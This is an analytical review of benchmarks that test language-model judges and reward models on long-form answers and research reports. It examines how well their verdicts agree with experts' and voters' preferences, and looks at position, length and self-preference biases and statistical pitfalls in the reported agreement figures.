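| LongJudgeBench | 1,944 items | Experts | Kept | None | 67.4% (Qwen3-Max with references) |

The best scores are not directly comparable, partly because the benchmarks have different chance levels. Random guessing would score 50% on SciArena-Eval and 25% on most of Long-form RewardBench, where the evaluator has to pick the best of four answers.

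### Labels based on a reference answer

LFQA-E has 1,618 questions, 1,026 in English and 592 in Chinese. The English questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five" and supply 6,130 of the comparisons. The Chinese questions come from practice papers for the college entrance exam and from postgraduate entrance exams. The human answers are by forum users with similar vote counts or students with similar marks. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o tidy the wording, and when they checked 100 tidied answers, they found that it had added a new point to one.

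The model answers come from Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which were already old when the benchmark appeared. Fan and colleagues chose them because answers from stronger models would have been harder for annotators to tell apart, and therefore more expensive to annotate. The benchmark thus shows how well evaluators distinguish between answers written by students, forum users and weak models, but not how well they distinguish between two good answers from current systems.

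One English question asks why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. According to the reference, extra fluid produces more urine, which pushes the stone out of the ureter. One answer says the ureters swell to pass the extra fluid, so the stone doesn't get stuck. The other says the pain does get worse and describes a hospital stay. The label favors the first answer because it shares more with the reference. The English references are top-ranked Reddit answers that two annotators approved, so a label can be right by the benchmark's rules even if the reference is wrong.

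In the main comparison, the best evaluator was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with 60.9%. GPT-4o scored 57.5%, and two Skywork reward models scored 54.0% and 52.2%. GPT-5, which Fan and colleagues tested separately, scored 62.5%. These scores weight the two languages equally, although English has five times as many comparisons. Weighting by the number of comparisons would raise GPT-5 to 64.0% and move ChatEval, in which several copies of a model discuss the answers, ahead of it, from 60.3% to 67.3%.

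Model judges rarely declared a tie. When annotators had labeled a pair as tied, the best judge agreed on only 9.2% of the English pairs and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. Ties explain only part of the 19-point gap between o1-mini and the human baseline, since leaving out the tied pairs raised o1-mini's score by about five points, to 65.8%.

Some low scores probably reflect verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read rather than poor judgment. When Fan and colleagues turned off the randomness they normally allowed in the judges' output, o1-mini fell to 31.0% and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 2.7% on the English pairs, both far worse than guessing. A small Qwen model improved from 49.6% to 59.7% on the English pairs when its prompt told it to put the verdict between two markers.

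Fan and colleagues also tested recent judges on the expert pairs from Xu and colleagues' study. GPT-5 scored 68.9% and GPT-4o 70.0%. Choosing the longer answer had scored 68% on that data. The set is small and the two studies may not have used exactly the same pairs, but there is little evidence here that GPT-5 predicts those experts' choices better than length does.

### Labels based on votes

LFQA-HP-1M is far larger, but votes supply about 95% of its labels. Jahan and colleagues tested evaluators on part of a sample of 5,074 pairs, about 70% of which were labelled by Reddit and Stack Exchange votes and the rest by direct comparisons. They report one accuracy for both kinds of label combined, so an evaluator that predicts direct comparisons well but votes badly would look average. Xu and colleagues' experts chose the Reddit answer with more votes only 62% of the time, which suggests that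 even an excellent judge of quality might score well below 100%.

Besides three language models, Jahan and colleagues tested a linear model based on nine features of each answer. Prompts to a language model supplied the scores for coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency. VeriScore, the claim checker described earlier, measured factuality, and separate tools measured most of the others. The linear model calculates:

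P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1d1 + w2d2 + … + w9d9)))

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features as the answer's score. Training on people's choices gave these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
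| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If answer A scores one point higher than B for coherence and the same on everything else, the model gives A a 64% chance of winning. If the one-point lead is in factuality instead, the chance is 51%. Most features are scored from 1 to 5, and even a four-point lead in factuality would raise the chance only to 55%.

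The low weight on factuality may mean that voters don't notice factual errors, which would fit with the difficulty non-experts have with unfamiliar topics. It could also be a measurement problem, because VeriScore marks some true claims as unsupported and a noisy feature tends to get too small a weight. The two answers to a question may also differ little in factuality, or coherence and completeness may already reflect some of the same differences. Fitting the model separately to votes and to experts' choices would help distinguish these explanations. If factuality mattered much more to the experts, the voters' lack of knowledge would be a likely cause.

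People may still like relevant answers despite the negative weight for relevance. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, detailed answers score highly for relevance but often lose. Another possibility is that relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness, since a language model scored all three. When features overlap heavily, a regression can give one a negative weight even if answers that score well on it usually win.

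The linear model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly. GPT-4o scored 69.4%, or 69.8% when its prompt defined the nine features, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout scored about 68%. With roughly 1,400 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so these differences are too small to establish that any model is better than the others.

Jahan and colleagues describe the linear model as free of position and length bias. It can't be affected by the order of the answers, because each answer gets its own score. But it could still have length bias, because the scores for coherence and completeness come from a language model. If that model overrates long answers, the linear model will too.

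SciArena-Eval also uses votes, but from people better placed to judge. The first phase of data collection involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. A researcher asks a question, and two models answer it using the same 30 extracts from scientific papers. The researcher chooses one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. About 8% of the 20,832 votes were ties and 3% rejected both answers. Zhao and colleagues left the ties out of SciArena-Eval and took 500 votes from each of four fields.

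These labels are unusually stable. When researchers judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 68.0% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A second expert agreed with the first on 82% of pairs. By the calculation used earlier for WebGPT, that agreement would limit a perfect evaluator's score to between 82% and 90%. The calculation is only approximate here because the researchers had more than two options, but the best judge, o3, scored 65.1%, far below that limit. GPT-5 scored 63.2%, or 60.6% with less reasoning.

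The votes also seem to depend on whether the citations support the answer. Zhao and colleagues had o4-mini check each citation for support, then added citations and length to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones had −0.154. On Search Arena, a public site for comparing models that search the web, the corresponding coefficients were 0.29 and 0.27, so visitors rewarded citations whether or not they were relevant. Length also had less influence on the researchers who voted (0.141) than on visitors to Chatbot Arena (0.25).

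Votes from the wider research community, collected later, are probably less reliable. Three of the study's authors reviewed 133 of them and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

### Labels made by language models

No person compares the answers in most of Long-form RewardBench. Huang and colleagues took prompts from existing datasets, including open-ended questions from the site Quora, and had more than 15 models answer them. They then created the labels in four steps:

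1. GPT-4o writes criteria for the prompt and gives them weights that add up to 10.
2. GPT-4o scores every answer against the criteria.
3. A program picks one answer at random as "chosen" and three lower-scoring ones as "rejected".
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the chosen answer with each rejected one, and the item stays only if the chosen answer clearly wins all three comparisons.

Unlike the other items, each math item has one correct and one incorrect solution, which existing checking methods identified. The overall score averages the math items with the others, although guessing would score 50% on math and 25% elsewhere. The table gives scores overall, for general questions, and for questions with retrieved documents.

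| Evaluator | Overall | Questions | Questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3 billion parameters) | 74.9% | 87.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 46.5% | 59.6% |

On general questions, the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 87.5% and a larger version scored 85.9%, while none of the other 20 evaluators scored above 61.1%. Yet both Skywork models were among the worst on questions with documents, where most other reward models did much better than they had on general questions. This reversal looks suspicious, and the two models' overall scores are also inconsistent with the rest of the table. An average weighted by group size matches the reported overall scores of the next five evaluators to within 0.1 points. For the smaller Skywork model, it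 gives 75.5%, but the reported score is 74.9%. For the larger one, it gives 72.9%, but the reported score is 71.5%. Until someone repeats the test, the 87.5% is weak evidence that a small reward model judges long answers exceptionally well.

A score of 58% here is also better than it looks next to the 60.9% on LFQA-E, because an evaluator is correct only if it ranks the chosen answer above all three rejected ones. Its accuracy on pairs could be anywhere from 58% to 86%. It is 58% if the evaluator ranks the chosen answer last whenever it makes a mistake, and 86% if each mistake involves only one rejected answer, since only 14% of the pairs are then wrong.

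Language-model judges did much worse when they rated each answer separately than when they saw all four and picked the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score fell from 69.2% to 36.7%, largely because it often gave several answers the same rating, and Huang and colleagues counted these ties as wrong. Reward models rarely produce ties because they output precise numbers.

### What agreement with a model's labels shows

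An evaluator that reproduces these labels can imitate the combined verdict of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is useful to a developer who wants a cheaper substitute for the two models, but it is weaker evidence that the evaluator reflects people's preferences. Suppose the labels match people's choices on 70% of pairs, and an evaluator matches the labels on 75%. The evaluator could agree with people on as few as 45% of pairs, if none of its departures from the labels corrects a mistake, or as many as 95%, if all of them do. If its departures are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, it agrees with people on 60%.

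GPT-4o helped create the labels but scored only 46.5% on general questions when it had to pick the best answer directly. The labels therefore depend not only on GPT-4o's overall preferences but also on the criteria it wrote, the separate scoring of each answer and Gemini's veto. The chosen answers mostly came from large commercial models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, so an evaluator could score well by recognizing the style of a stronger model.

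Other research suggests that language models share many of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on seven datasets with ordered scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the datasets' labels. On at least five, even the two judges that agreed least agreed more with each other than any judge did with the labels.

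In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, five of the eight judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3) agreed more with one another than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human preferences.

Other judges agree less with each other. On the English pairs in LFQA-E, the kappas between several evaluators were close to zero, although most of these evaluators did better than chance. Some of that disagreement may come from unreadable verdicts, but the older models tested there may also have had more varied weaknesses than the newer ones in *LLMAdBench*.

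### Errors at known positions

The planted-error test described earlier, in which GPT-4o did worse on longer answers, does not need a judge's opinion because the researchers know which copy of an answer contains the error.

The harmful statements came from a prepared list, but GPT-4o wrote the factual errors, making each false statement suit the surrounding text. GPT-4o was therefore tested on errors it had written, which may have made them easier or harder for it to notice. The test also depends on the matching statement in the clean copy being true.

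The number of errors in each pair affects how to interpret the fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe one insertion per 1,000 tokens, but each pair seems to contain only one error. The test has 7,200 pairs, exactly the number needed for 100 prompts, two kinds of error and one pair for each of 36 possible positions (one position at 1,000 tokens, two at 2,000 and so on up to eight). Measuring accuracy by position also makes more sense if each pair has a single error. If so, the error makes up a smaller part of a longer answer, which may partly explain why GPT-4o did worse on longer answers.

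The test checks only whether an evaluator can find false statements. An evaluator that finds them all could still fail to notice that a 5,000-token answer repeats itself or never addresses the question.

### Biases in the verdicts

A judge should give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and found that accuracy rose by 0.5 points for GPT-4o and fell by 1.7 to 2.0 points for the other two models. However, accuracy can stay stable even when many verdicts change, because changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong.

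*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* measures how often a judge picks the same position after the two answers are swapped. GPT-5.2 did so on 46.0% of creative writing pairs and 55.6% of medical review pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%. Kimi K2.6 was much more consistent, at 10.6% and 23.3%. Averaging a judge's results over both orders prevents position from favoring either answer, but it can't produce a reliable preference from a judge that mostly chooses by position.

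Like people's choices, a judge's verdicts can form cycles. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three answers, or in half of the sets where the first two verdicts leave a cycle possible. All three judges produced fewer cycles than random verdicts would, but a system that used Gemini's verdicts to find the best of several answers could reach different results depending on which pairs it compared first.

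Bias toward longer answers is a more familiar problem. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. Gemini showed a similar imbalance (248 to 184), and Llama a smaller one (232 to 199) that could be chance. Interpreting these counts requires knowing how often people preferred the longer answer. If they usually did, a judge that ignored length would mostly err toward the shorter one, and the real bias would be stronger than the counts suggest.

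Xian and colleagues compared language-model judges' scores with human ratings of 2,079 answers by seven models. On open questions from Yahoo! Answers, the judges' scores rose more with answer length than people's did. The judges seldom gave long answers low scores, while people did so more often. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that the judges have no significant length bias, but they report one in their results and conclusion.

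An example from LongJudgeBench shows how length can mislead a judge. A chemist asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered software commands and general background, but included only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it a score of 9.26, compared with 5.87 from human experts.

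Xian and colleagues also looked for other influences on the judges' scores:

- **Question type.** The judges matched people least well on questions that call for evidence or personal experience. On questions about experience and on comparisons, they were better at judging how informative an answer was than whether it was correct.
- **Style.** With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o tended to give higher scores to answers with rarer words. People's ratings of answers to the Yahoo! and Wikipedia questions showed no clear link with rare words.
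- **Authorship.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each rated their own answers more favorably than the other two judges did. In one comparison, Gemini's answers won 46.8% of the time by its own verdicts and about 26% by the others'.

The three judges were biased towards their own answers but still ranked the models in the same order. The gaps between the models were large on those ASQA questions. Xian and colleagues used questions about Wikipedia pages, on which the models' average scores were close together. Changing the judge's randomness setting then moved GPT-4o between second and sixth place out of ten.

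More detailed instructions can reduce some errors. On ASQA, they raised GPT-4o's average correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.55. But no single arrangement of the prompt worked best for every model's answers, so a prompt tuned on one set of systems may work less well on another.

Jahan and colleagues also made small changes to the wording of answers. Replacing words with synonyms reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by a relative 2.6%. Adding misspellings and similar errors reduced it by a relative 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%. The drop for synonyms is more clearly a fault in the judge, because a reader might reasonably think less of an answer full of typing errors. The researchers designed both sets of changes to mislead a different, smaller model, so changes aimed at GPT-4o might have had more effect.

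### Long answers and long inputs

Some benchmarks with "long" in their name test evaluators on long source material rather than long answers. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which is easy to confuse with Long-form RewardBench. Its evaluators read a question, up to 128,000 tokens of source material, and two or more answers, which may be quite short. The main difficulty is finding the passage that shows which answer is right. When answers are long, the evaluator has to judge organization, repetition and omissions, even if there is no source to read.

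Tang and colleagues tested four language models as judges. With fewer than 1,000 tokens of source material, one of them was nearly 100% accurate on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four were below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0% on a reasoning task. Poor judgment alone can't easily explain that score, because random choices between two answers would be right about half the time. Judges given long inputs often failed to follow the required format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

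Tang and colleagues labeled as better whichever answer scored higher on an automatic measure suited to the task. For summaries the measure was ROUGE-L, so a judge could be marked wrong for recognizing a better summary with different wording. The labels are probably more reliable for questions with one short correct answer. Evaluators of research reports need to handle both long texts and long sources, since they have to check one against the other.

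### Scores of newer judges

Most of these results come from judges released in 2024 or 2025. LongJudgeBench includes several from 2026 and shows little sign of rapid progress. Without a reference or rubric, GLM-5.1 had the highest average at 60.9%, and GPT-5.2 averaged only 46.1%. References raised the average across all the judges from 53.3% to 58.7%. The best result, Qwen3-Max's 67.4%, excludes creative writing, which had no suitable references.

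GPT-5.2's low average is surprising because guessing would score about 50% on most of the tasks. When it ranked survey articles by content quality, it agreed with experts on only 20% to 33% of pairs. The benchmark counts refusals, overlong inputs and unmatched ties as errors, so GPT-5.2 may have lost many points without preferring the worse article. Accuracy fell as texts got longer on three of the six datasets, but showed no steady decline on the other three.

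Judges scored much higher on *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests them on answers to legal questions, than on the benchmarks for long answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9%, GPT-5.5 83.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 83.0%. Most of the difference probably comes from the test rather than from newer judges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 81.1%. Reference answers helped the judges, as they did on LongJudgeBench.

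Some newer benchmarks test how well judges rank whole systems, as well as how well they judge single answers. *DSArena* (2026), which covers data-science reports, fits one Bradley-Terry ranking to people's votes on 500 pairs and another to each judge's votes on the same pairs, then compares the rankings. In *JudgeArena* (2026), one set-up using the small model GPT-5.4-nano agreed only weakly with the labels on single items (kappa 0.11), but its ranking of systems correlated at 0.73 with the reference ranking. The uncertainty range for that correlation is wide, from 0.37 to 0.91, so the ranking could be only roughly right or nearly correct.

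## Checking research-report benchmarks against experts

Benchmarks for deep research systems use a language-model judge to score reports. To check the scores, developers usually have experts judge a sample of the same reports. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), for example, compares its judge's verdicts with the majority verdicts of doctoral students in computer science, 11 of whom supplied over 300 annotations. Hwang and colleagues found 17 benchmarks for scientific or research reports. Developers had compared scores with human judgments for 12 of them, and six of those comparisons used overall preferences between reports.

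Hwang and colleagues then examined this practice on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. They asked whether a judge that agrees with experts' overall preferences also measures the separate qualities it is meant to.

### How ScholarQA-CS2 scores a report

The benchmark has 200 questions that real users asked about computer science, half for development and half for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each report and calculates four scores:

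- Answer recall is the share of the points in the question's rubric that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they are attached to.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The final score is the average of the four, so half of it depends on citations. The developers added answer relevance because they had noticed that deep research systems go off topic more often than they invent facts.

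Language models also write the benchmark's rubrics. On 25 questions, experts ranked these rubrics against ones written by people and ones a model wrote from its own knowledge. The benchmark's rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, while the human-written ones won 28%.

### Three ways of asking experts

Hwang and colleagues hired five freelancers, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had done computer science annotation before.

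In the first setting, an expert read a randomly assigned question with reports from three of six systems, then awarded the reports gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three preference pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair.

In the second setting, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five questions within or near their own field. Before awarding medals, they assessed the qualities that the benchmark measures. They flagged irrelevant passages, rated on a five-point scale how well each report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This took about 90 minutes per question, twice as long as awarding medals alone, and produced 60 pairs.

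The third setting used the same procedure, but all five experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research. This gave 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues call the annotators "near-experts" in the second setting and "deep experts" in the third, although they were mostly the same people.

The judge's scores are precise numbers that almost never tie, so the researchers counted two scores as tied if the gap between them was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that ties were about as common for the judge as for the experts.

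### Ranking systems and judging single reports

In the first setting, Kendall's tau between the judge and the experts was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for single reports. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, and 0.25 means 62.5%.

Agreement can be much higher at one of these levels than at the other. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions, and experts prefer A's report on 60 of them. The judge also has a 60% chance of choosing A on each question, but its choices are unrelated to the experts' choices. About 97% of the time, the judge will prefer A on more than half of the questions and so rank the systems as the experts do. But it will choose the same report as the experts on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the questions, on average.

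More questions make such a ranking more reliable, unless the judge consistently overrates one system. In that case, the extra questions only make the wrong ranking more certain. Something like this may have happened with Elicit, a commercial research assistant.

| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
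| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The first system shares the benchmark's name, and the second is a smaller model trained on question-answer pairs from a live service. The two rankings disagree on four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those four include Elicit. These ranks give a tau of 0.47, slightly above the reported 0.40, perhaps because Hwang and colleagues averaged separate results for the two halves of the question set.

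Without Elicit, the reported tau rises to 0.70, and it reaches 1.00 on pairs where the two experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues had converted all the reports to a common format so that style wouldn't favor any system, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse. If so, the experts rated Elicit lower than they would have rated the reports its users see, and the judge may have been more accurate. But the researchers left Elicit out after seeing that it caused disagreement, and the perfect correlation covers only five systems. The 0.40 for all six systems is a safer estimate of how well the benchmark would do on a new set of systems, but it is rough because six is a small sample.

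### How close the judge came to the experts

The judge matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, and the experts matched each other on 55.0%. Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree among themselves. But this comparison makes the judge look better than it is, because a judge could match individual experts on 77.5% of pairs. It would do so by giving the experts' shared label wherever they agreed (55%) and one of their two labels everywhere else (half of the remaining 45%, or 22.5%). The actual judge was right on only 62.4% of the pairs where the experts agreed, so disagreement between the two experts can't explain most of its errors there.

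Using a more capable judge made little difference. Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with five other judge set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and overall agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. The judges' scores correlated strongly with one another (0.73 to 0.92), perhaps partly because the judges used the same rubrics.

The choice of systems had a much larger effect, and it changed the judge's agreement with experts even more than it changed the experts' agreement with each other.

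| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Best, middle and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |

The example with systems A and B shows how this can happen. If experts and the judge each choose A's report 90% of the time instead of 60%, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, even though the judge still can't identify the questions on which B did better. If the systems are equally good, agreement falls to 50%. The real figures include ties, which lower them further. Even with the small samples mentioned earlier, a difference of 40 points is far too large to be chance. A developer could make the same judge look excellent or poor by choosing which systems to compare.

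### Rating one quality at a time

In the second and third settings, Hwang and colleagues could compare each of the judge's scores with both the expert's overall ranking and the expert's direct rating of the same quality. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the expert agreed.

| Judge's score | Near-experts, ranking | Near-experts, direct rating | Deep experts, ranking | Deep experts, direct rating |
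|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of the four | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

For answer recall, the judge's agreement with near-experts rose from 25.0% to 58.3% when they rated coverage directly instead of ranking reports by preference. The judge was measuring something they recognized as coverage, but coverage alone didn't decide which report they preferred. A developer who had only the rankings would have wrongly concluded that the judge couldn't measure coverage.

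Some of the increase may come from ties. Two reports can easily get the same rating on a five-point scale, and the researchers adjusted the judge's tie threshold to match. Tau, which depends on the order of the reports, rose from 0.00 to 0.49 for near-experts but only from 0.09 to 0.21 for deep experts. The improvement is therefore more convincing for near-experts.

Direct ratings didn't help check citation precision, probably because experts and the judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers 80 claims that the judge had already assessed. When they assessed whether a claim had full support, their verdict matched the judge's in 69% of cases. For single citations, the match was 75%. Leaving out Elicit raised these figures to 75% and 81%. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge was more lenient. This could inflate every system's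 citation score without changing the ranking much.

### Near-experts and deep experts

The judge's overall score agreed with near-experts' rankings on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts' rankings on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but not how a specialist would. That is plausible, since a specialist knows which papers a report should have cited. But with so few pairs, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The questions also differed, and the mathematician took part only in the third setting. Replacing Elicit with another system, Falcon, in the third setting should have raised agreement, so Elicit is unlikely to explain the drop.

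When experts flagged irrelevant passages, however, the judge agreed more with deep experts (54.7%) than with near-experts (43.3%). Hwang and colleagues later showed experts 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had disagreed about, along with the judge's reasons if it had given any. With or without reasons, the experts insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

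The experts also seemed to weigh the qualities differently. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. This fits the earlier example of two annotators who agree on every score but choose different answers. However, the evidence for any one expert is limited, because nobody ranked more than 30 pairs in these two settings. All the results depend on five people and on questions almost entirely about computer science, so a different panel might have produced noticeably different figures.

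### DeepResearch Bench

In another widely used benchmark, the figures for systems and single reports are even further apart. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected 100 research tasks from experts in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Their method for scoring reports, called RACE, has four steps:

1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides how much comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability should each count for the task.
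2. It writes weighted criteria for each of the four.
3. It reads the report alongside a reference report and gives both a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
4. A program combines each report's scores using the weights, then divides the new report's total by the sum of the two totals.

If the new report gets 6 and the reference gets 8, the result is 6/14, or 43%. A result of 50% means the judge gave both reports the same score. Google's Gemini-based system had the highest result, at 48.9%, and OpenAI's had 47.0%. Google's system also wrote the reference reports, and the judge was a Gemini model.

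To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant knowledge. Three of them scored four systems' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks, which took 225 hours in total. The systems' average scores from RACE and from the experts had a correlation of 0.995, but this is based on only four systems. A plain prompt that asked the judge to score the reports directly had a correlation of 0.989, yet it matched the experts' preferences on only 58.9% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for RACE.

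Within single tasks, RACE's scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with the experts' scores, after Du and colleagues removed 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores were too inconsistent. Removing the reference report lowered pair agreement by 4.8 points, while removing all the weights lowered it by only 0.2, so the weights don't explain most of the benefit over the plain prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well as Gemini as the judge, with 70.8%, so the agreement is less likely to depend on using Gemini.

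RACE agreed with the experts about three points more often than the experts agreed with each other (68.4% of pairs), so Du and colleagues say that it surpasses agreement among humans. But they compared RACE with the average of three experts, which is a steadier target than one expert's opinion. The lead is also smaller than the margin of error, which is about five points with 300 pairs.

*AgentDisCo* (2026) still uses RACE, with a new set of questions and the AgentDisCo system's own reports as references. It omits DeepResearch Bench's separate citation check because many cited web pages have since disappeared, so a low citation score could reflect a dead link instead of an unsupported claim.

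### Comparing the agreement figures

Hwang and colleagues list their results beside those of other benchmarks. The original papers show that the judge's percentages measure different things.

| Benchmark | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | What the judge had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% | Experts' preferences, including ties |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% | Preferences based on three experts' average scores |
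| OpenScholar | 68% | About 50% | Five-point scores for organization and coverage |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 74% | The most common choice, with ties apparently left out |

The 50% agreement reported for OpenScholar is the most misleading figure to compare with those of the other benchmarks. *OpenScholar* (2024), a version of which was published in *Nature* according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), had 16 experts compare model answers with answers written by other experts. The experts' 68% agreement refers to those preferences. The 50% comes from a separate check of how often an evaluator model, scoring answers from 1 to 5, gave exactly the expert's score. Guessing evenly among five scores would match 20% of the time, so 50% is better than it looks beside the other benchmarks. But most answers received high scores, and the evaluator's correlations with experts were weak, from 0.10 to 0.34 for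 organization and coverage and slightly negative for relevance.

On ResearchQA, Yifei and colleagues used easier conditions. They scored judges against a two-way label based on the experts' most common choice, and gave partial credit for ties or for changing the verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Their experts also compared answers written from 20 short passages rather than full research reports. Comparing the 84% with ScholarQA-CS2's 55.0% therefore can't show whether one group of experts was more reliable.

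Some developers adjust the judge until it agrees with people. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes repeatedly changing the judge's prompts until its scores for 120 reports closely matched the experts' averages. The judge will probably match experts less closely on new reports, because its prompts were adjusted to fit these ones.

Showing people the judge's answer first can raise agreement much further. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and explanations for 254 criteria across ten cases from DeepResearch Bench, and called 97.5% of them reasonable. But annotators may call a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one independently. After seeing the judge's relevance judgments, Hwang and colleagues' experts defended their own in fewer than a fifth of the disputed cases. Some of those changes were probably corrections,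 like the ones DeepFact's experts made after reading an agent's evidence.

### Later results

Preferences between long reports can be fairly consistent when more people judge them. Lv and colleagues report that individual experts agreed on 71.4% of their 5,651 pairs, and all three experts agreed on 57.8%. Kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. Their trained rubric writer chose the preferred report 65.7% of the time. They treat 71.4% as the practical upper limit and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But they tested the model against the majority of three experts rather than a single expert. By the earlier calculation, the limit for such labels is between 71% and 92%, depending on how concentrated the disagreement is. The model may therefore have much more room to improve.

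A judge may come closer to the limit on other reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed with each other 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with individuals 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. If every pair were equally difficult, a judge that always gave the majority view would match individuals about 70% of the time. However, the uncertainty range for the 68% is 54% to 80%.

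Detailed instructions probably help people and model judges agree. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), models and three people used the same rubric to score 40 generated survey articles on seven qualities. Average agreement was above 0.80, both among the people and between the people and the models. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated 72 reports from six systems for breadth, depth and overall quality. The benchmark's scores had average rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the experts' average ratings, compared with 0.59 within tasks for DeepResearch Bench. The two benchmarks were tested on different systems and tasks, so DRBench Pro's scoring method isn't necessarily better.

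*LitReview Arena* (2026) compares a judge with experts on 500 pairs of literature reviews, both on each pair and on the final ranking of systems. A judge can rank systems well but still judge individual reports poorly, and reporting both results makes this easier to notice.

The ranking of systems can depend on who judges them. For the data-science reports in *DSArena*, rankings based on people's votes correlated only weakly to moderately with rankings based on the judges' votes. People chose the report from the system that had made more tool calls, such as running code, 60.6% of the time, while the judges did so 67.9% of the time on average. The judges also favored systems that produced more files, while people leaned more towards reports with more visual content. Adding more questions will not average out such differences.
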